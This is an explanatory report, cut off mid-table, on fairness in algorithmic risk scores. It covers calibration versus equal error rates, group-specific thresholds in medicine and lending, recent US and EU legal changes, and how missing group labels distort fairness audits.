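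An error gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is defective. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that error rates generally differ between groups even when each group has the best possible model. They also identify a case where better prediction creates the gap. Suppose a disease is more common in one group, but symptoms have the same distribution among sick people in both groups, and likewise among healthy people. A score computed without group membership then has equal error rates across groups at every threshold, but it isn't calibrated within each group. Adding group membership to the model corrects the calibration but makes the error rates unequal.

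The argument for a single threshold is strongest when the score is calibrated within each group. In the worked example, it was not calibrated, and people who scored between 50 and 59 had a 20% risk in A and a 28% risk in B. Because a missed case was three times as harmful as a false alarm, the appropriate threshold was a risk of 25%. Separate cut-offs of 60 for A and 50 for B applied that standard to both groups and reduced the total harm. Kleinberg and his co-authors note that when a score is miscalibrated by group, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently.

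The result depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If it were only twice as harmful, it would make sense to flag only people whose risk was above about 33%. Nobody scoring between 50 and 59 in either group would then qualify, and the total harm under the common cut-off of 60 would be 2 × 60 + 88 = 208. Lowering B's cut-off to 50 would still equalise the true positive rates, but it would raise the total harm to 220, because it would flag another 72 people whose average risk was only 28%.

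The hospital could also correct the score itself by replacing each person's score with the share of sick people in their group and score band. A single cut-off on this calibrated score would minimise the total harm from errors, whether the right level was 25% or 33%. Moving one group's cut-off to equalise error rates would then treat people of equal risk differently, and the objection would apply in full.

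Calibration alone does not make a single threshold fair. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Both racial groups reoffend at a rate of 20%. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores individual information about white defendants and assigns them all a risk of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated. With a single threshold of 30%, the official detains the Black defendants with a 40% risk and no white defendants. An organisation that defends a single threshold therefore has to show that its score is calibrated and that it uses the available information equally well for each group.

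### Decisions that depend on a fixed risk

In medicine, the right threshold often comes from evidence about the treatment. US guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event is above 7.5%. Above 20%, they recommend considering high-intensity treatment. Clinical trials suggest that the benefits outweigh the side effects at these levels. If a fairness adjustment changes what a score of 7.5% means, doctors who follow the guidelines will treat the wrong patients.

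Researchers tested this problem with data from six long-running US heart studies, covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79. They compared error rates and calibration for Black women, Black men, women of all other races and men of all other races. They used 80% of the records for training, 10% for recalibration and 10% for testing. The first model had no fairness requirement. A second version recalibrated its predictions separately for each group. A third model was trained with a penalty for unequal false positive and false negative rates at the two treatment thresholds, which pushed it towards equalised odds.

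For each version, they compared the guideline threshold with the actual risk of patients who had that score:

| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained towards equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor following the guidelines with the equalised odds model would start to consider statins at an actual risk of about 4%, and high-intensity treatment only at about 44%. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 33% to 54%, all of it far above 20%. The model ranked patients almost as well as the unconstrained one, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.822 compared with 0.827, so a standard check of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

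The penalty did reduce the gaps it targeted. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates fell from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4. Recalibration widened the gaps in missed cases, raising the standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.8 points. It also did not help every group at the 20% threshold, where the model went from overestimating Black men's risk by about 3 points to underestimating it by about 7. The researchers suggest this may be because the recalibration sample was small and included few people with a high predicted risk.

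This experiment changed the model's training, so it does not directly test separate thresholds. But separate thresholds leave the scores alone and change the risk at which each group receives treatment, which can create the same conflict with a guideline. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, gives an example from lung cancer screening, using a standard risk model and data from the US National Lung Screening Trial. Doctors would normally recommend a scan at a risk of 2%, where the expected benefits equal the costs.

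| Group | Lung cancer cases missed at a 2% cut-off | Cut-off at which every group misses about 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% |
| White | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% |

The new cut-offs would find more cancers among Hispanic and Asian patients. They would also send people for scans at a risk as low as 1.1%, where Coots and her co-authors expect screening to do more harm than good, for example through complications from unnecessary biopsies. Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.3% would lose a scan they could expect to benefit from. The change would be larger under demographic parity, which would raise the cut-off for Black patients to about 2.6%.

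Coots and her co-authors recommend judging an algorithm by its effect on patients rather than by whether its error rates match. They assume that the risk estimates are accurate for each group and that a 2% threshold strikes the right balance of benefit and harm for each group. If the model underestimated the risk for Hispanic patients, a lower cut-off for them could bring the actual risk at which they are screened closer to 2%. If a treatment had more side effects in women than in men, separate thresholds would make sense even with perfectly calibrated scores.

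Error rates can also become more equal without any clear effect on health. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates a feverish child's risk of a urinary tract infection. Its developers replaced race in the model with the duration of the fever and any history of infection. True positive rates for Black and other children became significantly more equal. To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers modelled the decisions that follow, from inserting a catheter to giving antibiotics, and assigned a value to each result. The average value hardly changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

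The calculator's advice on catheters changed for 34 of 112 Black children and 43 of 180 other children. The gap in expected value between the two groups narrowed from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant. With only 292 children, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. It also based its values on financial costs, which may not reflect what matters most to a family.

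### Levelling down and lotteries

A rule can achieve parity by making one group worse off without helping another. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Derek Parfit made it a well-known objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In an extreme case, a hospital that flags nobody satisfies equalised odds, because its true positive rate and false positive rate are zero in every group.

Equal opportunity allows levelling down too. In the worked example, lowering B's cut-off to 50 closes the gap by finding more sick people in B. Raising A's cut-off to 70 would also close it, but this misses 20 more sick people in A and finds nobody new in B. Both rules meet the criterion exactly:

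| Rule | True positive rate in both groups | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower B's cut-off to 50 | 80% | 40 | 140 |
| Raise A's cut-off to 70 | 60% | 80 | 68 |

The software's choice of rule depends on how the hospital weighs missed cases against false alarms. Lowering B's cut-off does less total harm only if a missed case is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm. A hospital that asked for the highest accuracy, which gives both mistakes equal weight, would get the rule that lowers A's true positive rate instead. It could prevent this by weighting the mistakes realistically, or by requiring that no group's true positive rate fall below its current level.

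Equalised odds is harder to defend. In the worked example, it produced more false alarms in A than equal opportunity did, without helping anyone else in B. Hardt and his co-authors argue in defence of separate thresholds that they create an incentive to collect better data. That incentive may help in the long run, but people in A get unnecessary flags in the meantime, and nothing guarantees that the better data will arrive.

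The levelling-down objection is strongest where a benefit is not scarce, as with the Black patients who would lose lung cancer screening under equal error rates. If a hospital has nurses for only 100 follow-up calls, giving more calls to group B leaves fewer for group A. A's loss is not levelling down in this sense, because someone in B gains from each call that A loses.

Deciding some cases by chance raises a separate problem. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines the version of equalised odds that sets two cut-offs for each group and gives applicants who score between them a fixed probability of approval. When applied to credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, this method gave white borrowers with scores of 25 and 49.5 the same 50% chance of a loan, although the borrower with the lower score was 6.6 times as likely to default. A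 white borrower with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with a score of 25.

The probabilities of getting a loan also differed between groups. Black borrowers between their two cut-offs had a 97.2% chance, which no white borrower could have, because white borrowers' chances were 0%, 50% or 100%. Small and his co-authors regard this as a further kind of unfairness, even though the groups' overall error rates match.

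Their solution replaces the fixed probability with a smooth curve, so the chance of approval rises gradually with the score. They limit how steep the curve can be so that a tiny change in score can't have a large effect. In tests on credit scores for four racial groups, and on COMPAS scores for four combinations of race and sex, this method kept the group error rates equal and treated people with similar scores more alike. But it still leaves some decisions to chance, and a rejected applicant may reasonably object to losing a loan in a draw when the lender had evidence that they would repay.

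Lotteries can be a fair way to share a scarce good among people with equal claims to it, but equalised odds uses them to discard information the organisation already has. This objection is much weaker against equal opportunity, where software randomises only to close small gaps between neighbouring cut-offs.

A rule can also defer some cases to a different decision-maker, such as a person who can collect more evidence, instead of drawing lots. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) start from calibrated scores and choose whom to defer so that the remaining people have the same distribution of scores in each group. A single threshold then gives these people equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Flagged people are also equally likely to have the outcome whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unflagged people.

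Deferring some cases to a second stage seems to escape the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and his co-authors, but only for the people who aren't deferred. The whole process, including the deferred cases, still cannot equalise all of the fairness measures in those theorems. Canetti and his co-authors suggest that people might still consider the procedure fair if the second stage never made a mistake. They tested three versions on COMPAS data, deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, or an equal share of each. Even the last version has to defer some people whose scores are fairly clear. If the second stage is slow or expensive, deferral places a new burden on those people, and whether they are deferred can depend on their group.

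### Different cut-offs as unequal treatment in law

Under US law, separate thresholds can lead to a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A single threshold with unequal error rates can lead to a claim of disparate impact, which means using an apparently neutral practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification, even if no one intended the harm.

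The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans separate thresholds for employment tests. Employers may not use different cut-off scores, adjust scores or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act does not define an employment-related test, so it is arguable whether a model that scores CVs counts as one. Even if it does not, the general ban on disparate treatment still applies.

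The ban arose from a dispute over "race-norming". From 1981, the US Employment Service encouraged state job agencies to convert scores on its general aptitude test into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. Agencies then used these percentiles to decide whom to refer to employers. A single cut-off on within-group percentiles selects the same share of each group, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out, so race-norming was in practice demographic parity through separate thresholds.

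The Justice Department objected in 1986 that adjusting job applicants' test scores by race was illegal discrimination. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1989 that the test predicted job performance only moderately well. Because of its errors, capable Black and Hispanic workers failed more often than equally capable white workers. The committee recommended that the score adjustments continue, for reasons similar to those now given for equal opportunity. Critics replied that an employer should not treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their race, and Congress sided with the critics in 1991.

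Courts have allowed some separate standards for men and women based on physical differences. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a male trainee challenged the FBI's fitness test, which required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. A federal appeals court held that different minimums can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for each sex. That reasoning would not help an employer defend separate thresholds by race.

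Credit law also restricts separate thresholds. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, sex and several other attributes in any part of a credit decision. It has a limited exception for age in statistically sound scoring systems, but a lender could not lawfully adopt the separate racial thresholds that Hardt and his co-authors calculated. Lenders could make some use of these attributes in special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. But in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, prohibits or restricts the use of race, sex or religion to target such programmes.

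The same rule states that the Act doesn't recognise disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the Bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the regulation began, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the Bureau's interpretation. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a long-established civil rights group has joined the legal challenge.

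Other federal agencies have made similar changes since an April 2025 executive order directed them to give disparate impact less priority. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July, the Education Department limited its definition of discrimination to intentional acts (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

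KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule that removes the disparate impact standard from the health department's regulations under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices. But the 1991 Act that banned separate cut-offs also wrote disparate impact into employment law, so workers can still sue on that basis unless Congress changes the statute.

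These changes reduce federal pressure on organisations to close gaps, but the restrictions on using race or sex to close them remain, so separate thresholds that were illegal before are still illegal. A hospital that sets thresholds by race, as New York City's public hospitals did in the study of their asthma model, could face a claim of intentional discrimination under Title VI. Thresholds by type of insurance, which the same hospitals used for readmission, do not raise that problem directly.

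EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination by race is unlawful in employment and in access to goods and services, with narrow exceptions such as positive action. Statistical accuracy is not necessarily a defence. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different prices based on their risks. Insurers could no longer do this for new contracts from December 2012.

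EU law on positive action is also strict. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate from the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex. An automatic lower threshold for women in hiring could fail for the same reason. Preferring the under-represented sex among candidates with roughly equal qualifications can be lawful if the employer also considers each candidate individually.

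In 2018 Finland's non-discrimination tribunal ruled against a lender whose credit scoring system gave people different points according to their sex, first language, age and place of residence. The man who complained would have qualified for credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Adding points for one group has the same effect as lowering that group's cut-off, so describing the adjustment as part of the score would not have avoided the objection. Whether an organisation may legally record these attributes is a separate question.

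### Different cut-offs for women and men in heart attack tests

Medicine is a partial counterexample to the legal objection, because doctors already openly use separate cut-offs when a test result means different things for different groups. EU law on sex discrimination in services accepts this in principle. Under that law, differences in healthcare that result from physical differences between women and men are not discrimination, because the two situations are not comparable.

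One example is troponin, a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Laboratories often define a high level as one above the 99th centile, the level that 99% of healthy people fall below. Healthy men tend to have higher levels than healthy women, so a shared cut-off can miss damage in women. Using the 99th centile for each sex as its cut-off gives healthy women and men the same 1% chance of a high result. This resembles requiring equal false positive rates, but among healthy volunteers rather than patients who arrive with chest pain.

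*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which ten Scottish hospitals introduced separate cut-offs for women and men. The trial included 48,282 patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition, 47% of them women. All the hospitals began with an older test that used a single cut-off for both sexes, either 40 or 50 nanograms per litre depending on the hospital. At randomly assigned times, they switched to a more sensitive test with cut-offs of 16 for women and 34 for men. Laboratories ran both tests throughout, but doctors saw only the results of the one in use.

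The new test and cut-offs identified heart damage in 1,470 more women (a 42% increase) and 301 more men (a 6% increase) than the old ones. Not all of these patients had had a heart attack, since other conditions can damage the heart. Doctors who reviewed the records found that diagnoses of the most common kind of heart attack, caused by a blocked artery, rose by 25% in women and 6% in men.

Treatment increased for both sexes, but the gap between them remained. Among patients with heart damage, the share who had a procedure to restore blood flow rose from 10% to 15% for women and from 26% to 34% for men. After the change, 16% of these women and 26% of these men received a new prescription for statins. Some of the difference could reflect age or the cause of the damage, because the women were on average seven years older and less often had a blocked artery. But even among patients whose heart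 attack was caused by a blocked artery, women were less likely to receive treatment.

The change did not clearly improve patients' health. Before it, 18% of women with heart damage had another heart attack or died of heart disease within a year, compared with 17% afterward. For men, the figures were 18% and 15%. When adjusted for differences between patients, the estimated risk after the change was 11% higher for women and 15% lower for men, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

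This trial is good evidence that a new test with separate cut-offs can find more cases in an under-diagnosed group. It is weaker evidence about the cut-offs alone, because the hospitals changed the test at the same time. The new test's 99th centile for women and men together is 26, so a trial that isolated the effect of separate cut-offs would compare using 16 and 34 with using 26 for everyone. The result also depended on what doctors did with the extra diagnoses. In TCTMD's *Sex-Specific Troponin Cutoffs Find Many More Women With Myocardial Injury*, a specialist named Hayes argues that better testing needs a plan for lowering the risk of the patients it identifies.

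Guidelines recommend sex-specific cut-offs, but *Sex- and population-specific 99th percentiles of troponin* (2024) acknowledges that evidence of a clinical benefit is sparse. Two other trials were designed to test the thresholds more directly. *DANSPOT* covers 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres, which switch from the manufacturers' shared cut-offs to separate ones based on healthy Danish women and men. It focuses on patients whose results fall between the old and new cut-offs, since only their classification changes. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin* describes CODE-MI, a Canadian trial that introduces a lower cut-off for women in 30 hospitals and measures diagnosis, treatment and health outcomes.

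## Past records that lack the protected attribute

Organisations often suspect that a system's error rates differ between groups only after it has been in use for some time. By then the records are closed, and they may not include the protected attribute. The organisation has everyone's score and outcome but knows the group of only some people, or of nobody, so it cannot calculate the group error rates that separate thresholds are meant to equalise.

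*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) draws on interviews that Holstein and colleagues published in 2019 with people who build machine learning products. Many interviewees found it hard to know which groups to check, and teams frequently discovered unfairness only after release. One engineer expected to learn of such problems only when someone "raises hell online". The interviews don't measure how common these problems are.

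An organisation is unlikely to have recorded an attribute that nobody thought to check. Mahamadou and his co-authors reviewed 73 healthcare studies of algorithmic fairness and found that 67% compared patients by sex, 64% by race or ethnicity and 36% by age, but only 8% by type of insurance. They also interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals, including one that predicts readmission, and identified 11 groups at particular risk of unfair treatment, most defined by social circumstances or medical condition.

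### US limits on asking

US lenders often have no data on race or sex because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bans questions about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* lists exceptions that include special purpose credit programmes, orders from a court or enforcement agency, and self-tests, in which a lender checks its own compliance. The CFPB's 2026 restrictions on special purpose programmes give lenders fewer occasions to ask.

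Mortgages are the main exception, because lenders must collect this information for certain loans secured on a home (CFPB, 2017). A bank can therefore compare error rates by race for its mortgages, but usually not for its credit cards or car loans. The ban makes deliberate discrimination harder, because a loan officer who doesn't know an applicant's race cannot easily act on it, but the ban also makes accidental gaps harder to find.

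A separate CFPB rule will require larger small-business lenders to collect demographic data from applicants. It took effect on 30 June 2026, but lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The 2023 version would have required lenders to record detailed racial and ethnic subgroups, and would have treated low response rates as evidence that a lender had discouraged applicants from answering. Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed-Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that the final version drops both provisions. Lenders will therefore record only broad categories and have less reason to worry if many applicants don't answer.

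The rule also keeps a firewall that generally prevents employees who make credit decisions from seeing the applicant's answers, as Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule* explains. A lender could use these records to measure a gap between groups after the fact, but its loan officers could not use them to choose a threshold for the next applicant.

### The EU's exception for detecting bias

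EU data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so an EU hospital or lender can normally record them under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal basis to record ethnicity or disability.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, includes an exception for finding and correcting bias. In its original form, the exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, while a deployer is an organisation that uses it. If a hospital bought a high-risk model, the vendor could rely on the exception but the hospital could not.

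The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the exception to deployers, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. Its preamble explains that a deployer's own actions can cause bias, as can less regulated systems, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission had proposed allowing such processing whenever it was necessary, but lawmakers restored the stricter test of strict necessity.

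The exception is now in Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which sets six conditions. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with up-to-date security, restrict access to authorised staff, and keep other parties from obtaining them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also document why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

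These conditions suit setting thresholds, after which the organisation can delete the group labels and keep the cut-offs. But it continues to need group labels to apply the thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data once the bias is corrected. Deletion also means that the hospital has to collect the labels again if it wants to check its thresholds two years later.

The first condition could sometimes rule out using individual records. Anonymous totals are enough for setting thresholds, so an organisation that can get them from a statistics office may struggle to show that it needs anyone's ethnicity. The exception also only permits organisations to use such data. Nobody has to answer a question about ethnicity, and Article 4a creates no duty for deployers and other newly covered organisations to look for bias.

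### Blanks, broad categories and outside vendors

People may withhold a protected attribute even where an organisation is allowed to ask for it. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, describe people who leave their gender out of health surveys because they value their privacy or think it irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination. They also cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Missing values are therefore not always accidental, and in the job example a check for unfair treatment would leave out the people most worried about it.

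US county data on COVID-19 cases did not include race because of failures in data collection during the pandemic. In *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) therefore labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group. These labels can show whether forecasts are worse for counties where Black people are the largest group, but not whether they are worse for Black people overall, many of whom live in other counties.

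A recorded category can also be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied about 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department, where patients could describe themselves as "Asian" or, more specifically, as "Asian - Chinese", for example. They divided four broad groups into 26 narrower ones and tested two established clinical risk scores and three models trained to predict hospital admission, a return visit within 72 hours, and either death or transfer to intensive care.

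The researchers compared the trained models' performance on each narrow group with their performance on the broad group that contained it, for 12 combinations of outcome and broad group. In all 12, at least one narrow group had a significantly different false positive rate. In eight, at least one had a significantly different false negative rate. Performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. Brazilian patients, for instance, received less accurate predictions than white patients as a whole for all three outcomes.

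One threshold for all Asian patients could equalise the average true positive rate while leaving Chinese and Indian patients with different rates. Only about 20% of patients in the study reported a narrower group, so even a hospital that offers detailed options may not learn much from them. Definitions of race also vary between studies. Mahamadou and his co-authors cite a review of 60 fairness papers that found 14 ways of classifying race, none of which matched the US Census standard.

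*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes colleges that buy dropout-prediction systems from outside vendors. The vendor controls the training data and features, and the college usually sees only the scores. The college may know students' ages and genders, but it cannot check whether the vendor had those details or how many students from each group were in the training data.

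### What goes wrong with complete cases

When group membership is missing for some people, the simplest response is to drop them and set thresholds using only the records that include the attribute, called the complete cases. This can hide the gap that the organisation is looking for.

In the worked example from earlier, groups A and B each had 100 sick people. Group A's true positive rate was 80% at a cut-off of 60. Group B needed a cut-off of 50 to reach the same rate. Now suppose the hospital recorded membership for only half of the sick people in each group. A's complete cases are typical of A, but B's had higher scores than the rest of B:

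| Cut-off for B | All 100 sick people flagged | Flagged among 50 with membership recorded | Flagged among 50 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 (60%) | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| 50 | 80 (80%) | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |

At a cut-off of 50, B's true positive rate is 80%, but it appears to be 90% in the complete cases. To match A's 80%, the hospital would raise B's cut-off to 60, where the rate in the complete cases is 80%. B's actual rate at that cut-off is 60%, so the hospital would miss another 20 sick people in B. If the hospital already used a common cut-off of 60, its audit would show no gap.

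The size of the error depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

rate in complete cases − true rate = (share missing) × (rate in complete cases − rate in missing cases)

At a cut-off of 50 this is 0.5 × (90% − 70%), or 10 percentage points. All three quantities refer to sick people in group B. The hospital cannot calculate the error from its own file, because it does not know which of the people with no recorded group belong to B.

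This could easily happen in practice. Patients who visit often give staff more chances to record their ethnicity. They also have longer medical histories, so a risk model that counts past diagnoses may give them higher scores. New patients would then be more likely to have both a blank for ethnicity and a score that is too low. The bias can also run the other way, and the hospital would then set B's cut-off too low and raise more false alarms than it intended.

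### When complete cases are enough

Complete cases give the right true positive rate if, among the sick people in each group, those with a recorded membership have the same distribution of scores as those without. Let M be 1 if the organisation recorded a person's membership and 0 if not. Complete cases suffice for equal opportunity if, for every group a and threshold t,

P(R ≥ t | Y = 1, A = a, M = 1) = P(R ≥ t | Y = 1, A = a)

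Equalised odds requires the same for people without the outcome.

This condition allows recording to depend on group and outcome. People in B can leave the question blank more often than people in A, as long as their reasons have nothing to do with their scores. B's rate is then based on fewer cases but is not biased. If the hospital asks every sick person and only some healthy ones, the true positive rates are unaffected.

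Other measures are more easily distorted. Suppose the hospital recorded membership for 50 of B's 100 sick people but only 100 of its 400 healthy people, regardless of their scores. At a cut-off of 50, the records that include membership give the correct true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 25%. But they give B a base rate of 33% rather than 20%, and a flagged share of 43% rather than 36%. A hospital aiming for demographic parity would therefore set the wrong threshold, while one aiming for equal opportunity could set the right one but would misjudge the number of false alarms unless it corrected the base rate.

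The hospital can check for signs that the complete cases are misleading, because it knows everyone's score and outcome, even when it doesn't know their group. In the example, 90% of sick people with a recorded group score 50 or above (45 from each group), but only 80% of those without one do (45 from A and 35 from B). This difference doesn't prove that the complete cases are misleading, since the people without a recorded group might include more members of a group with lower scores. Equal percentages wouldn't prove that the complete cases are safe to use either, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

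If the hospital knows why membership is missing, it may be able to correct the bias by weighting. Suppose 60 of the 100 sick people in each group are regular patients and 40 are new, and staff recorded membership for 40 of the regulars and 10 of the new patients. In B, all the regulars score at least 50, but only half of the new patients do. The complete cases therefore contain 40 flagged regulars and 5 flagged new patients, which gives the misleading 90%. If each regular patient counts as 60/40, or 1.5 people, and each new patient as 40/10, or 4 people, the estimate becomes

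(40 × 1.5 + 5 × 4) / (40 × 1.5 + 10 × 4) = 80/100 = 80%

The hospital can find these weights by comparing all regular and all new patients, if staff were equally likely to record membership in both groups. Weighting fails if membership is missing for a reason the file doesn't contain, such as a fear of discrimination that also keeps people away from doctors.

### Ways to repair the records

The most direct repair is to go back and ask people for the missing information. A message through a patient portal or banking app costs little, lets people describe themselves, and can bring replies within weeks. But someone who was refused a loan has less reason to help the lender than someone who got one. Because the decision depended on the score, a survey after the decision can create the kind of bias that makes complete cases misleading. Some patients will also have moved or died. To get consent,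 the organisation must explain clearly why it wants the information and assure people that refusing has no consequences. For most US loans, a lender could ask only under an exception such as a self-test.

Linking the file to other records can fill in most of the blanks at once, without relying on thousands of people to answer a message. The Federal Reserve did this for its credit-score study, obtaining race from the Social Security Administration. Linking requires an identifier that both files share and an agreement between the two bodies, which can take much longer to negotiate than the matching takes. People who deliberately left the question blank may also object to an organisation getting the answer elsewhere. If the body with the group labels returns only totals for each group, the organisation can set thresholds without learning anyone's group. Some people, such as recent immigrants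 or people who have changed their names, may still not be matched, and their scores may differ from those of people who are.

A sample survey costs more per person but far less in total than pursuing everyone. The organisation chooses a random sample of people with blanks and tries hard to reach all of them, by phone or in person if necessary. For equal opportunity, it needs to contact only people who had the outcome. In the example, the hospital has 100 sick people whose group it doesn't know. Suppose it reaches a random 40 of them and finds that 20 belong to B, 14 of whom scored at least 50. It can then estimate that the blanks include 50 people from B with a true positive rate of 70%, or 35 out of 50. Adding the 45 out of 50 from the complete cases gives 80 out of 100.

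Such a small sample would leave a lot of uncertainty, but it would not repeat the bias in the complete cases. That advantage disappears if half of the sample refuses to answer. If an organisation can contact people, a small survey with a high response rate is therefore usually a better first step than a mass mailing with a low one.

The organisation can also start recording group membership for new people and wait for their outcomes. A hospital that predicts readmission within a month would soon have useful records, but a lender that tracks defaults over 18 to 24 months would keep making unequal errors for about two years before it could set separate thresholds.

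### Six adjustments to student risk scores

A study from Ontario shows what can happen when an organisation has incomplete records and a model it cannot change. McConvey and her co-authors obtained records from a public college that uses software to identify students at risk of leaving. They kept 168,550 records of students starting their first semester, 97,599 for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. They counted students as successful if they completed the programme within the permitted time.

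The researchers could not run experiments on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type on half of the records. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate the replica's scores and choose adjustments, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138. After training the replica, they treated it as a sealed product, as the college has to treat the vendor's model. They then applied six published methods for adjusting a finished model's output, changing some of the methods to fit these limits.

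The researchers could check fairness only by age, gender and residency (domestic or international). The file had no data on race, ethnicity or disability. The college had recorded for only 47% of students whether they were the first in their family to attend college, which the researchers judged too incomplete for a fairness analysis. They also left out funding source because its categories were poor. Both attributes were still inputs to the model, so they could affect its predictions, but nobody could reliably measure whether its errors differed by either one.

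For gender, the college had combined non-binary students, students who chose "Other" or "Prefer not to say", and students with missing data into one "unknown gender" category. This category had 154 people, only 42 of them in the test set. Before any adjustment, the model correctly predicted success for 67% of the successful students in this category, compared with 97% of women and 93% of men. The 95% interval for the 67% runs from 43% to 88%, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

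Keeping an "unknown gender" category is better than deleting it, because deletion would remove the students in it from the audit. But a threshold for this category would treat a non-binary student and a student whose gender was left blank on the form as members of the same group. If the college redesigned its form, the category could contain quite different people the following year, and the old threshold would have no clear meaning.

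In this study, a "positive" prediction means that the student will succeed, so the college flags the students with negative predictions for help. A false positive is a struggling student whom the college never contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The results for residency show how differently the methods behaved:

| Method | How it adjusts predictions | Predictions changed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
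|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair | Tunes one threshold for everyone | 942 | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | Rescales the scores separately for each group | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions according to group | 1,141 | 38% | 58% |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that it rates as biased | 76 | 44% | 55% |
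| Bias mitigation | Corrects predictions for a group it treats as disadvantaged | 706 | 44% | 77% |
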